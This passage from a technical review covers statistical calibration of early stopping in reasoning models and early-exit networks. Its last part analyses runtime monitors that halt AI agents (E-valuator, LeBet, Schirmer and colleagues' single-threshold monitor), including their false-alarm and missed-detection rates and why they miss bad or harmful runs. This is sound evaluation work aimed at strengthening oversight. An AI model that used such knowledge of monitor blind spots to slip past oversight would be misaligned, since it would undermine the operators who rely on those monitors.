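Alternatively, the developer can use Learn-then-Test on pairs of thresholds and certify a pair only if it passes the tests for both risks. With 100 values for each threshold, there are 10,000 pairs, and the Bonferroni correction would allow only 22 losses in 1,000 questions. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) reduces the number of tests by first searching for combinations that no other combination beats on every objective.

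### Guarantees for questions that stop early

The error rate among the earliest stops can be high even when the bound on lost-correct risk is valid. In the example, the lost-correct risk is 2% over all questions and 5% among the 400 that stop. If 100 of those stop at the first check and 15 of them are losses, the rate among the earliest stops is 15%.

*Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the guarantee conditional on stopping time. It studies classifiers that read a sequence piece by piece and may answer before the end. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set, its method keeps the lost-correct rate at or below α among all cases that stop by time t, for every t by which any cases have stopped. By the final time step, this group includes every case, so the ordinary lost-correct guarantee follows.

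A language model that answers multiple-choice questions about long documents illustrates the difference. The experiment used 3,073 questions for calibration and 1,536 for testing, with α = 10% and δ = 1%. A single threshold calibrated with Learn-then-Test met the 10% target on average, but the rate tended to be higher among questions where the model stopped early. The conditional method kept the rate below 10% at every time step, but it stopped at the first step on fewer questions, so the stronger guarantee reduced the savings.

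The conditional method uses a separate threshold at each time step, which makes the search much harder. With ten steps and 101 possible values at each, there are more than 10²⁰ combinations. Ringel and colleagues therefore first search for a small set of promising combinations, then test only those.

The guarantee from Ringel and colleagues is cumulative, so it can hold even when the loss rate at one step is high. Suppose 100 questions stop at the first step with 2 losses, and 50 stop at the second with 13. The loss rate is 15/150, or 10%, among all questions that stop by the second step, but 26% among those that stop exactly at the second step. Ringel and colleagues consider a useful guarantee for each exact stopping time infeasible without making assumptions about the data, which they want to avoid.

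### When no useful threshold exists

A system that gives too many wrong answers can't reach a low error rate without withholding some of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the error rate among submitted answers must be at most α, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers whenever μ is greater than α.

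Suppose 240 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong and the target error rate among submitted answers is 10%. If the system withholds 156 wrong answers, 84 errors remain among the 844 it submits, which is just under 10%. The system therefore has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even if its confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every right one. More calibration data or a tighter statistical bound can't reduce this minimum.

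Real confidence scores don't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, so real systems withhold more answers than the minimum. Before filtering, the model that Chen and Li tested on Omni-MATH answered 30.3% of problems incorrectly. Their target allowed wrong answers on 6.5% of all problems, so the system had to withhold answers to at least 23.8%. It withheld answers to 37.2%, and about a third of those answers were right.

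Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were answering questions, classifying text, and extracting names or structured data from it. At strict targets, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, a bound that uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and a betting-based bound certified 80, or about 11%.

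The main obstacle was the models' high error rate. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, 80% of answers were wrong on average, so meeting a 10% error target would require withholding at least 78% of answers. Even with a 40% target, only 13% of the question-answering combinations passed.

This limit applies to the error rate among submitted answers. A reasoning model that is always allowed to continue to the end can meet any target for lost-correct risk by never stopping early, because that risk counts only the correct answers lost by stopping early. Dong and colleagues therefore include full reasoning as a fallback. When no early-stopping rule passes their test, the model reasons to the end, so the guarantee still holds but no tokens are saved.

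## Experiments on networks and reasoning models that stop when confident

In the experiments described here, calibration and test cases come from the same source, usually because the researchers split one dataset at random. A random split makes the cases exchangeable, so a method with an exact guarantee should meet its target on average with any model. A clear miss suggests a coding error or an approximation in the method. Meeting the target on a random split doesn't show that the threshold will still work if the questions change over time.

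### Early exit on four language tasks

Habib and Shihab attached output heads to the layers of two small language networks, BERT-base and DistilBERT. The tasks were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and MNLI (a similar task with three possible answers). For SST-2, BoolQ and MNLI, they trained the heads five times and drew 20 calibration-test splits each time. RTE has little data, so they used one fixed split with 498 calibration and 277 test examples. On the tasks with two possible answers, the network stopped at the first head whose prediction set contained only one answer.

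The table gives averages over the eight combinations of task and network, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size | Time, as a share of the full network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration at each exit | 81.4% | 1.22 | 51% |
| Running maximum over the path | 90.1% | 1.41 | 71% |
| MinSE | 90.3% | 1.40 | 70% |
| Confidence sequence | 91.1% | 1.54 | 76% |
| Even split of α | 95.4% | 1.71 | 79% |

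Coverage with separate calibration was below target in all eight combinations, ranging from 76.9% to 84.9%. Separate calibration was the fastest method partly because it stopped on wrong answers that the other methods would have continued past.

Coverage was still well above the worst case. At this 90% target, four exits that err on different inputs would reduce coverage to 60%. The measured coverage of 81.4% is about what two exits with independent errors would give (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%), so the errors of real exits overlap heavily.

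The running maximum and MinSE look equally good here, but the reported time for MinSE is probably too low. The version that Habib and Shihab use needs the prediction sets from all exits, while the 70% seems to count only the layers up to the chosen exit.

The comparison also lists 90.0% for the risk-control method from *Fast yet Safe*, which returns single answers. The full networks average only about 81% accuracy, so that figure can't be accuracy over all inputs. The method would have to withhold many answers to reach 90%, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

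Savings varied widely between tasks. With BERT on SST-2, the running-maximum method took 30% of the full network's time and returned a single answer for 97% of inputs. Those answers were right 90.3% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the full network. Many users would accept losing about three points of accuracy for a 70% reduction in time.

With DistilBERT on RTE, the method met its coverage target but was nearly useless. Coverage was 90.3%, but 68% of the sets contained both possible answers, and the method took 92% as long as running the full network. When it returned a single answer, it was right 69.7% of the time, no better than the full network does on all inputs.

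Habib and Shihab also varied the amount of calibration data for BERT on MNLI. With 100 examples, coverage averaged 90.5%, but its standard deviation across calibration sets was 2.8 points and the lowest coverage was 84.1%. With 1,500 examples, the standard deviation was 0.6 points and the lowest coverage was 88.8%.

### An image network with 24 exits

Corrections for multiple exits matter more in a longer network. Habib and Shihab tested their 24-exit image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They calibrated on images held out from the training data and tested on the official test set, again with a 90% target. The table gives the average number of labels per prediction set when the network could stop at any exit, with the share of the full running time in brackets.

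| Method | 100 calibration images | 500 calibration images | 2,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 3.11 (60%) | 2.76 (57%) | 2.63 (55%) |
| MinSE | 3.91 (73%) | 3.18 (65%) | 2.82 (59%) |
| Confidence sequence | 4.47 (82%) | 3.54 (71%) | 3.03 (63%) |
| Even split of α | 100 (100%) | 4.05 (78%) | 3.34 (68%) |

With 100 calibration images, splitting α across 24 exits returned all 100 classes for every photograph, and the network never stopped early, because 100 examples are too few for a finite threshold at each exit. Splitting α also failed with 12 exits but worked with eight. The running maximum's sets grew only from 3.02 to 3.11 labels as the number of exits rose from 4 to 24.

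The running maximum's advantage over MinSE shrinks with more data, from an average of 0.80 fewer labels with 100 images to 0.19 fewer with 2,000. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 24-exit network with 1,000 calibration images averaged 7.86 labels with the running maximum and 13.88 with an even split.

The experiment also tested the claim that an operator can change the stopping rule without recalibrating. After a single calibration on 500 images, the network was run with three rules, which let it stop once its set had at most 1, 4 or 16 labels. Average set sizes were 1.94, 2.76 and 5.48, and running times were 68%, 57% and 52% of the full network's. Coverage stayed between 90.0% and 90.4%. With a limit of one label, the average still exceeds 1 because the set never gets that small for some images, and the network then returns its final set.

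These sets are useful only when the user needs an answer quickly. The full network's top label is right 93.6% of the time, which makes it more reliable than the early set of two or three labels. The running maximum causes part of the sets' extra size. The method also needs a manageable number of labels, and the method almost never stopped early when the candidates were a language model's entire vocabulary.

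### Reasoning models with 50 calibration questions

The experiments on reasoning and question answering mostly use downloadable models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, though one also includes GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are smaller or older than those in wide use in December 2026. The proofs apply to any model, but stopping early may not save as much computation in larger or newer models, because the savings depend on how much unnecessary reasoning a model writes and how well its confidence predicts its errors.

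In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They randomly split the problems 40 times, each time using 50 for calibration and the rest for testing, and tried every target from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They measured the stopped-and-wrong rate and the loss from giving up too soon.

The experiments compared two ways of choosing a threshold. The uncorrected version accepts any threshold whose observed loss on the 50 problems meets the target. Its test risk was acceptable on average but exceeded the target on many individual splits. The problem was worse for the threshold for giving up, which has more adjustable parameters and so fits the noise in a small sample more easily. The corrected version adds the Hoeffding margin to the observed loss, and its test risk stayed below the target.

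That success is largely due to the size of the margin. The paper doesn't state the value of δ, but at δ = 5% the corrected method would reject even a threshold with no calibration errors for any target below 17%. At such strict targets, the method controls risk by never letting the model stop early. The exact binomial bound would accept an error-free threshold at any target above about 5.8%.

On AIME, the Hoeffding bound's wide margin also made up for the lack of a correction for searching many thresholds, but a tighter bound might not.

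When the method could choose among several confidence signals for Qwen3-8B, it consistently selected a trained probe as the most efficient. Wang and colleagues trained that probe on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and the test collection covers 1983 to 2025. If the two sets overlap, the probe was trained on most of the test questions. Randomly splitting the collection into calibration and test halves wouldn't reveal this, because the probe would perform equally well on both. The error rate would therefore appear to be under control even if the probe did much worse on next year's competition.

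In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of adding the second threshold, the one for giving up. They mixed AIME problems with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and varied the share that the model could solve within its full token budget. With three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, stopping on high confidence provided most of the token savings. With equal numbers, or three unsolvable questions for every solvable one, many runs never reached the confidence threshold and used the whole budget. Adding the second threshold saved tokens in these two mixes, at similar accuracy.

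### What a trial answer can reveal

Most early-stopping papers measure savings against full reasoning. Dong and colleagues argue that the right baseline is a much simpler policy, which stops reasoning after the same number of tokens on every question. Their problem about two people's ages shows why a more elaborate rule may not do better.

Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on a word problem in which Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The model had to find Allen's age in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers recorded the answer it would have given at seven points in that reasoning.

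| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops when two successive trial answers agree would stop at 128 tokens and return 99, Allen's present age. Requiring three matching answers avoids this mistake but delays the stop to 1,024 tokens. Once the tokens for the trial answers are counted, this stricter rule saves fewer than ten of the 1,065 tokens that full reasoning and its final answer take.

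A fixed budget of 512 tokens returns 109 and uses 517 tokens in total, a saving of 51%. But a budget of 384 would return 119. The fixed budget works well here only because someone chose the right length, and the same length has to be used for every question.

### A learned rule against a fixed budget

Dong and colleagues' learned rule checks up to 14 trial answers per question. At each check, a logistic regression uses eight features to estimate the probability that stopping now is safe. The features include the model's confidence, how long the answer has stayed the same and how often the reasoning contains words such as "wait".

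Stopping is "safe" here unless it gives a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would get right. Stopping is therefore always safe when full reasoning ends in a wrong answer, even if the trial answer is wrong too. Training the rule on this label, instead of on whether the trial answer is correct, increased savings by 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points on mathematics with the two Qwen3 models.

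The experiment covered 15 combinations of model and task. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two models trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B. The tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), algebra with multiple-choice answers (AQuA), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and GPQA. For each combination, Dong and colleagues randomly split the questions into equal halves 50 times, which gave between 99 and 660 calibration questions. They used Learn-then-Test to keep lost-correct risk at or below 5% with 95% confidence.

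The learned rule saved more tokens than the fixed budget in seven combinations and fewer in eight. The table gives the average savings for some of these combinations.

| Task | Model | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| GSM8K | R1-Qwen-7B | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| MATH-500 | R1-Llama-8B | 21.2% | 14.9% |
| AQuA | Qwen3-8B | 18.7% | 29.1% |
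| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |

Averaged over all 15 combinations, the learned rule saved 22.7% and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. In six combinations, which one saved more changed from split to split.

Dong and colleagues tested four rules that each use a single signal, including confidence in the trial answer and agreement between successive answers, and used the calibration data to choose among them. The chosen rule saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later have corrected, so a 5% limit requires a threshold so high that few questions reach it early. The fixed budget needs no signal and shortens every long run.

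The fixed budget did best on MMLU-Pro because, even with full reasoning, the models get 18% to 41% of its questions wrong, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 8% for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Cutting off a run that would have ended in a wrong answer never counts as a loss. Such runs account for 12 to 20 percentage points of the fixed budget's 24% to 33% savings on MMLU-Pro.

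The models also answer many GPQA questions incorrectly, but their correct answers can come very late. For one in ten of the GPQA questions that the Qwen3 models get right, the answer settles only after roughly 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with about 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed budget for GPQA has to allow for these late answers, while the learned rule can stop sooner on the other questions.

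### How firm the comparison is

Measured risk stayed below the 5% target, averaging at most 3.4% for the fixed budget and 3.6% for the learned rule. The gap results from the 95% confidence requirement. With 660 calibration questions, the binomial test accepts a threshold only if it incurs a loss on at most 23 of them, or 3.5%.

The choice of test affected the saving more than most choices of stopping signal did. When Dong and colleagues replaced the binomial test with the Hoeffding bound, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%. Keeping the binomial test but dividing δ among all the thresholds reduced the saving to 13.8%. A developer who calibrates on a few hundred questions with the Hoeffding bound could conclude that early stopping doesn't work.

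The ranking also depends on the risk target. In eight of the 15 combinations, the better policy changed at least once as the target rose from 5% to 20%. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA, the learned rule went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 behind. With the same model on MMLU-Pro, it went from 14.3 points behind to 2.0 ahead.

Fifty splits of one set of recorded runs can make such differences look more certain than they are. Dong and colleagues recorded one chain of thought per question, then generated new ones with two other random seeds for two combinations of dataset and model. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule led by 15.7 to 19.4 points every time. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead.

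An operator can use the calibration data to choose between the two types of policy by certifying each at half the error level and deploying the one that uses less computation. This saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than always using either type. The one poor result was on GPQA with Qwen3-32B, where there were only 99 calibration questions and the stricter test reduced the saving from 19.2% to 7.6%. *CATS* also uses conformal risk control to set computation per question, but chooses among a model's preset levels of reasoning effort.

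Token savings shorten waiting times if the server can reuse its work. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the learned rule took 80% of the time of full reasoning and the fixed budget took 93%. On MMLU-Pro, the learned rule took 65% and the fixed budget 60%. If an API charges for resent text, customers also pay to resend the reasoning so far for each trial answer. Assuming resent tokens cost a quarter as much as generated ones, the learned rule with 14 checks saved no money for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, while the fixed budget still saved about a quarter of the cost on each.

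Training a model to reason less can save more tokens than stopping it early, but it comes with no guarantee. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink-7B, a version of R1-Qwen-7B that other researchers had trained to skip unnecessary reasoning. On MATH-500, it used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original and lost only 3.4% of the questions, while the best certified policy saved 24.9% of tokens. On MMLU-Pro, however, it lost 9.5% of the questions and saved fewer tokens than the fixed budget.

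### Stopping on internal activations

According to Wang and colleagues, *Thought Calibration* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe on the model's activations to predict whether the current answer already matches the one the model would eventually give. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold for stopping. Because the probe doesn't predict whether the answer is correct, the method can also stop on questions the model won't solve.

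Dong and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind on Qwen3-8B, using the same splits and the same 5% limit. The rule stayed within the limit on both tasks, with a measured risk of 2.2% on MATH-500 and 3.3% on MMLU-Pro. On MATH-500 it saved 14.1% of tokens, about as much as the fixed budget but much less than the learned rule, which saved 25.2%. On MMLU-Pro it saved 18.9%, less than either the fixed budget or the learned rule.

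This experiment shows that a valid threshold on internal activations can save less computation than a fixed cut-off that needs no access to the model. It tested only one linear classifier on one model, and the classifier was trained to predict whether stopping was safe rather than whether the answer had settled, so the experiment isn't a replication of *Thought Calibration*.

### Questions that need several searches

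MiCP, Zhou and colleagues' method for models that search for documents between turns, has only an approximate guarantee. Testing on a random split is more informative for such a method because no proof ensures the result.

The experiments tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-4o-mini on five collections of factual questions. Questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly require a single fact, while those in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining facts from several documents. The HotpotQA tests also included ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching. For each collection, the experiments used 300 questions to choose the error budgets, 300 for calibration and 300 for testing, and the results are averages over three random splits. The target error rate ranged from 5% to 25%.

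Coverage was at or slightly above the target in nearly all cases. This suggests that the flaws in the proof did little harm on these data, but it is weak evidence for the guarantee. The scores are frequencies among 15 sampled answers, so many tie, which tends to raise coverage and can hide a shortfall elsewhere. The results also combine all questions, so they don't test the stronger claim that coverage holds separately for questions whose correct answer appears at some turn.

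Early stopping reduced the number of turns modestly. Without it, every question takes three turns. With it, Qwen3.5-9B averaged between 2.5 and 2.7 turns on most collections and 1.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions follow fixed templates. GPT-4o-mini showed no reduction on Natural Questions, averaging 3.0 turns.

Many of the answer sets were too large to use. On MuSiQue, the sets from Qwen3.5-9B contained 43 answers on average, most of those the model had sampled. GPT-4o-mini's sets on TriviaQA averaged about two. Stopping early made the sets smaller in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task and larger in five. The largest proportional increase was for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, from 2.7 answers to 3.5.

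### Withholding answers under a hard token cap

Chen and Li study the case where a model stops because it has run out of tokens. They calibrate whether to submit an answer, not when to stop. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches its token allowance, the system inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and makes it answer. The system then submits the answer only if it passes the filter on its least probable tokens.

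They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to answer correctly within the cap, then froze it and calibrated the filter on 500 mathematics problems from the DAPO collection. The filter was meant to keep wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all problems. The table gives results on 500 other DAPO problems.

| System | Token cap | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
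| Original model, uninterrupted | 4,000 | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Original model, forced to answer | 4,000 | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Trained model, forced to answer | 4,000 | 41.4% | 18.9% |
| Trained model with calibrated filter | 4,000 | 33.9% | 7.1% |
| Original model, uninterrupted | 8,000 | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Forcing an answer recovers many correct solutions but also produces many wrong ones, and training increases both. The filter removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about a fifth of the right ones. The original model with twice the tokens solved slightly more problems and made far fewer errors, because it answers only when it has finished reasoning. The filter is therefore useful mainly when the token cap can't be raised.

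The rate of wrong answers was 7.1%, above the 6.5% target, but this doesn't contradict the guarantee. Conformal risk control limits the average rate over many calibration and test sets. With 500 problems in each set, a single result typically differs from that average by about 1.5 points. The measured rate met its target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, cap and target.

Chen and Li also split the same problems 2,000 times. The average rate of wrong submissions was 6.41% on DAPO and 6.31% on Omni-MATH, a harder collection. The theory predicts both rates almost exactly. With 300 calibration problems, as in their main Omni-MATH test, the expected rate is 19/301, or 6.31%, for any model that makes enough mistakes and has no tied scores. A far better or worse confidence score would have given the same average, so the 2,000 splits confirm that the calibration code works but not that the filter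 is useful.

Chen and Li also gave the mathematics-trained model programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using 300 for calibration and 300 for testing, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. The filter reduced wrong submissions from 11.8% to 4.8% of all problems, and 91.9% of the programs it let through were correct.

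## Experiments on monitors that halt agents

A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs it halts, and its missed detection rate is the share of bad runs it never halts. The two rates cover different runs, so a bound on one doesn't limit the other. A monitor that halts 5% of runs at random has a false alarm rate of 5% and misses 95% of the bad runs.

In most of the experiments below, a bad run is one that ends in a wrong answer or an unfinished task, and in a few it is one that produces harmful output. Most of the monitors guarantee only a false alarm rate, so only experiments can show how many bad runs they catch and how early.

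### How E-valuator sets its threshold

E-valuator, the monitor from Sadhuka and colleagues, measures evidence of failure by dividing how likely the verifier's scores so far would be on a failing run by how likely they would be on a successful one. If the score distributions for both kinds of run are known exactly, no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm on failing runs than this likelihood ratio.

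The method estimates this ratio from labelled trajectories. For each step, it trains a logistic regression that estimates the probability of success from the scores so far. Bayes' rule then gives

evidence = (probability of failure / probability of success) × (share of successful runs / share of failing runs).

Suppose 60% of runs succeed and the regression gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The evidence is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. If the regression gives it a 60% chance, the same as an average run, the evidence is 1.

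Because an estimated ratio rules out the threshold 1/α from Ville's inequality, the method sets its threshold on separate trajectories that succeeded:

1. Record the highest evidence that each of the n successful trajectories reaches at any step.
2. Find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success rate 1−α is at least k with probability at most δ.
3. Use the k-th smallest of the n maxima as the threshold.

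The false alarm rate is then at most α with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data. With 100 successful trajectories, α = 10% and δ = 5%, k is 96, so the monitor would have halted four of the 100. This method applies the exact binomial bound from the section on stopping thresholds to the maximum over a whole run. The maxwise rule of Xie and colleagues also uses that maximum, but with a conformal rank instead of the binomial bound.

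The proof requires independent trajectories from the distribution that the monitor will run on. It makes no assumptions about the verifier or the estimated ratio, so a poor estimate reduces detections but doesn't break the false alarm guarantee.

### How many labelled runs the guarantee needs

The highest threshold that the calibration data can provide is the largest of the n maxima. It is too low only if all n maxima fall below the true 1−α quantile, which happens with probability at most (1−α)^n. This must not exceed δ, so the method needs

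n ≥ log(δ) / log(1−α).

With fewer successful trajectories, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never halts anything. (One line in the paper's appendix prints the inequality backwards, but the algorithm has it right.)

| Guarantee on the false alarm rate | Successful trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| At most 5%, with 95% confidence | 59 |
| At most 1%, with 95% confidence | 299 |
| At most 1%, with 99% confidence | 459 |
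| At most 5% on average, as in the experiments | 116 |
| At most 1% on average, as in the experiments | 765 |

The last two rows are higher because Sadhuka and colleagues obtain an average guarantee by choosing α and δ to sum to the target, with α set to nine tenths of it. An ordinary conformal rank on the same maxima would give an average guarantee of 5% with 19 trajectories, or 1% with 99.

The developer has to label more runs than the table shows, because half of the calibration data is used to estimate the ratio and failing runs don't count towards n. On the MATH problems, where the agent succeeded 57% of the time, getting 59 usable successes takes about 207 labelled runs. Sadhuka and colleagues also tried 100 labelled runs on MATH, which would leave about 28 successes for the threshold. With their split, a 10% target needs 49 successes, so the monitor could not have halted any runs at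 that target. They found that a few hundred runs were enough for good results.

### Bounding missed detections instead

The same formula applies to missed detections, but n then counts harmful runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of harmful runs takes at least 299 labelled harmful runs. If one run in a thousand is harmful, the developer would have to collect and label about 299,000 runs to get that many. Testers can produce harmful runs much faster by provoking the agent, but the guarantee then covers only the kind of harm they provoke.

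Taken literally, the hypothesis swap that Sadhuka and colleagues suggest also changes what the monitor does. The test now collects evidence that the run will succeed, and crossing the threshold clears the run. The monitor flags a bad run only if it reaches the end without being cleared, so the swapped test bounds missed detections but never halts a run early.

A more direct approach keeps the evidence of failure and lowers the threshold until nearly all the labelled bad runs would cross it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this with raw verifier scores. On MATH, the missed detection rate stayed within its target, but strict targets led to many false alarms, more for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, than for Mistral-7B, which solves 26%. Schirmer and colleagues describe E-valuator as unable to control missed detections, but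 the same calibration would work with E-valuator's evidence.

### E-valuator on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues ran experiments on three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step on MATH, AIME and MMLU-Pro, and a pretrained model scored each step. Two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, handled the other datasets, and Claude Haiku 3.5 output a probability of success after each tool call. The results are averages over 50 random splits, each using 20% of the data for calibration.

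E-valuator's false alarm rate stayed within the target on all six datasets, as expected on random splits, so the share of failing runs it caught is more informative. The table gives the results for HotpotQA at a target false alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, halt below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
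| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Few operators would accept a monitor that halts 31% of successful runs. The comparison between the last two rows also unfairly favors E-valuator, because both methods had the same 40% allowance for false alarms but the calibrated threshold on the raw score used much less of it. A likely reason is that Claude Haiku 3.5 writes its probabilities as text and tends to repeat a few round numbers. Many runs then tie at the threshold, and the method can't halt some of them without halting all. E-valuator has the advantage of using the whole history of scores, which separates more of these runs, but the table doesn't show how the two methods compare at equal false alarm rates.

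The token savings should also be compared with the savings from skipping problems at random. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save about as many tokens and reduce accuracy to about 48%. The best result, on one dataset, was 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which is clearly better than skipping a fifth of the problems at random.

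### A single threshold does about as well

The monitor from Schirmer and colleagues halts the agent the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold. They calibrated this threshold once with conformal risk control, which bounds the average false alarm rate, and once with an upper confidence bound. They compared both versions with two versions of E-valuator, one using its calibrated threshold and the other using 1/α. All four monitors used the same verifier scores and calibration data.

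The tests covered MATH solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and FineHarm, a set of single exchanges labeled for harmfulness. Only the 1/α version of E-valuator exceeded its false alarm target, with Mistral-7B at targets of 5% and 10%. In experiments by Sadhuka and colleagues, a similar rule exceeded its target on four of the six datasets.

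On MATH, the single threshold with the upper confidence bound caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator. E-valuator caught more harmful conversations than any other method in the provocation data, while the single threshold caught the most on FineHarm.

These results look different from the 36% in the HotpotQA table, although the rule there is nearly the same. The verifier probably explains much of the difference. For MATH, Schirmer and colleagues used a newer verifier whose scores are continuous probabilities, so ties should be rare and a low score at one step may be informative enough. The single-threshold rule also doesn't require estimating a ratio. It can use all the successful calibration runs to set its threshold, and it doesn't need enough long runs to train a separate classifier for late steps.

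### Which monitor raises the alarm earlier

The papers' results on speed also seem to conflict. On MATH with a 30% target, Sadhuka and colleagues report that E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps on failing runs, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold raised alarms about halfway through the run, and both versions of E-valuator raised them much later.

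The two averages may not cover the same runs. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the bad runs that a monitor catches. Sadhuka and colleagues describe an average for failing runs but don't say how they count those the monitor never halts. If they count those runs at full length, catching more of them lowers the average.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 runs of ten steps each fail. Monitor A halts 40 of them, all at step 4, and monitor B halts 80, at step 6 on average.

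| Monitor | Average over caught runs | Average over all failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 steps | 7.6 steps |
| B | 6.0 steps | 6.8 steps |

Monitor A looks faster in one column and monitor B in the other. B may even have halted A's 40 runs as early as A did, if the extra runs B caught were harder and took longer to detect.

But the counting rule can't explain the whole disagreement. On FineHarm, the single threshold caught more harmful outputs and caught them earlier, so it would be better by either average. On MATH, the version with the upper confidence bound caught wrong solutions earlier than the calibrated E-valuator did, and caught about as many. The different verifiers are again a plausible cause. An operator choosing between the two methods would do best to run both on their own verifier's scores, which takes little computation once the scores exist.

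### Learned rules on software tasks

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built LeBet, a monitor that needs no verifier. It looks for simple warning signs, such as a tool error or a repeated action, and learns which combinations of them separate failing runs from successful ones. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, where an agent fixes reported problems in real software projects, using 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small model that solved 18% of the evaluation tasks.

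The search chose seven rules from combinations of 5,356 conditions. One rule fires if at least eight repeated failed actions occur in the last 50 steps. At each step, the monitor multiplies its evidence by about 1.065 if any rule fires and by about 0.768 if none does. It halts the agent when the evidence reaches 100. It starts checking at step 50, but the evidence can't reach 100 before step 73, even if a rule fires at every step.

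| Result on the 120 evaluation runs | LeBet | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs halted | 29 of 98 (29.59%) | 0 |
| Successful runs halted | 3 of 22 (13.64%) | 0 |
| Tokens saved | 34.46% | 0% |
| Success rate among completed runs | 21.59% | 18.33% |

The developer sets two allowances for false alarms. LeBet permits 10% of successful runs to trigger the rules more often than a reference level and adds 1% for chance, for a nominal target of 11%. The measured false alarm rate of 13.64% is slightly higher, but it comes from only 22 successful runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 35%.

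The guarantee assumes that past and future successful runs are exchangeable with each other, and likewise past and future failing runs. It also assumes that learning is stable, meaning that changing a few training runs rarely changes the monitor's behavior by much. Stability allows Chen and colleagues to choose the rules and set the reference level on the same 180 runs, which would otherwise be the tuning fault described earlier.

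Even under these assumptions, 11% is a best case, because the full bound adds terms for instability and for the limited number of training runs, only 34 of which succeeded. With perfect stability and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 36% for the 10% allowance. The theorem therefore guarantees little for an experiment this small, and the measured rates are better evidence.

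LeBet saved about a third of the tokens and lost about a seventh of the successes, which is much better than skipping a third of the tasks. The only baseline in the results table is letting every run finish. A fixed step limit would be another natural baseline because LeBet halts only long runs, and fixed budgets did surprisingly well against learned rules in Dong and colleagues' reasoning experiments.

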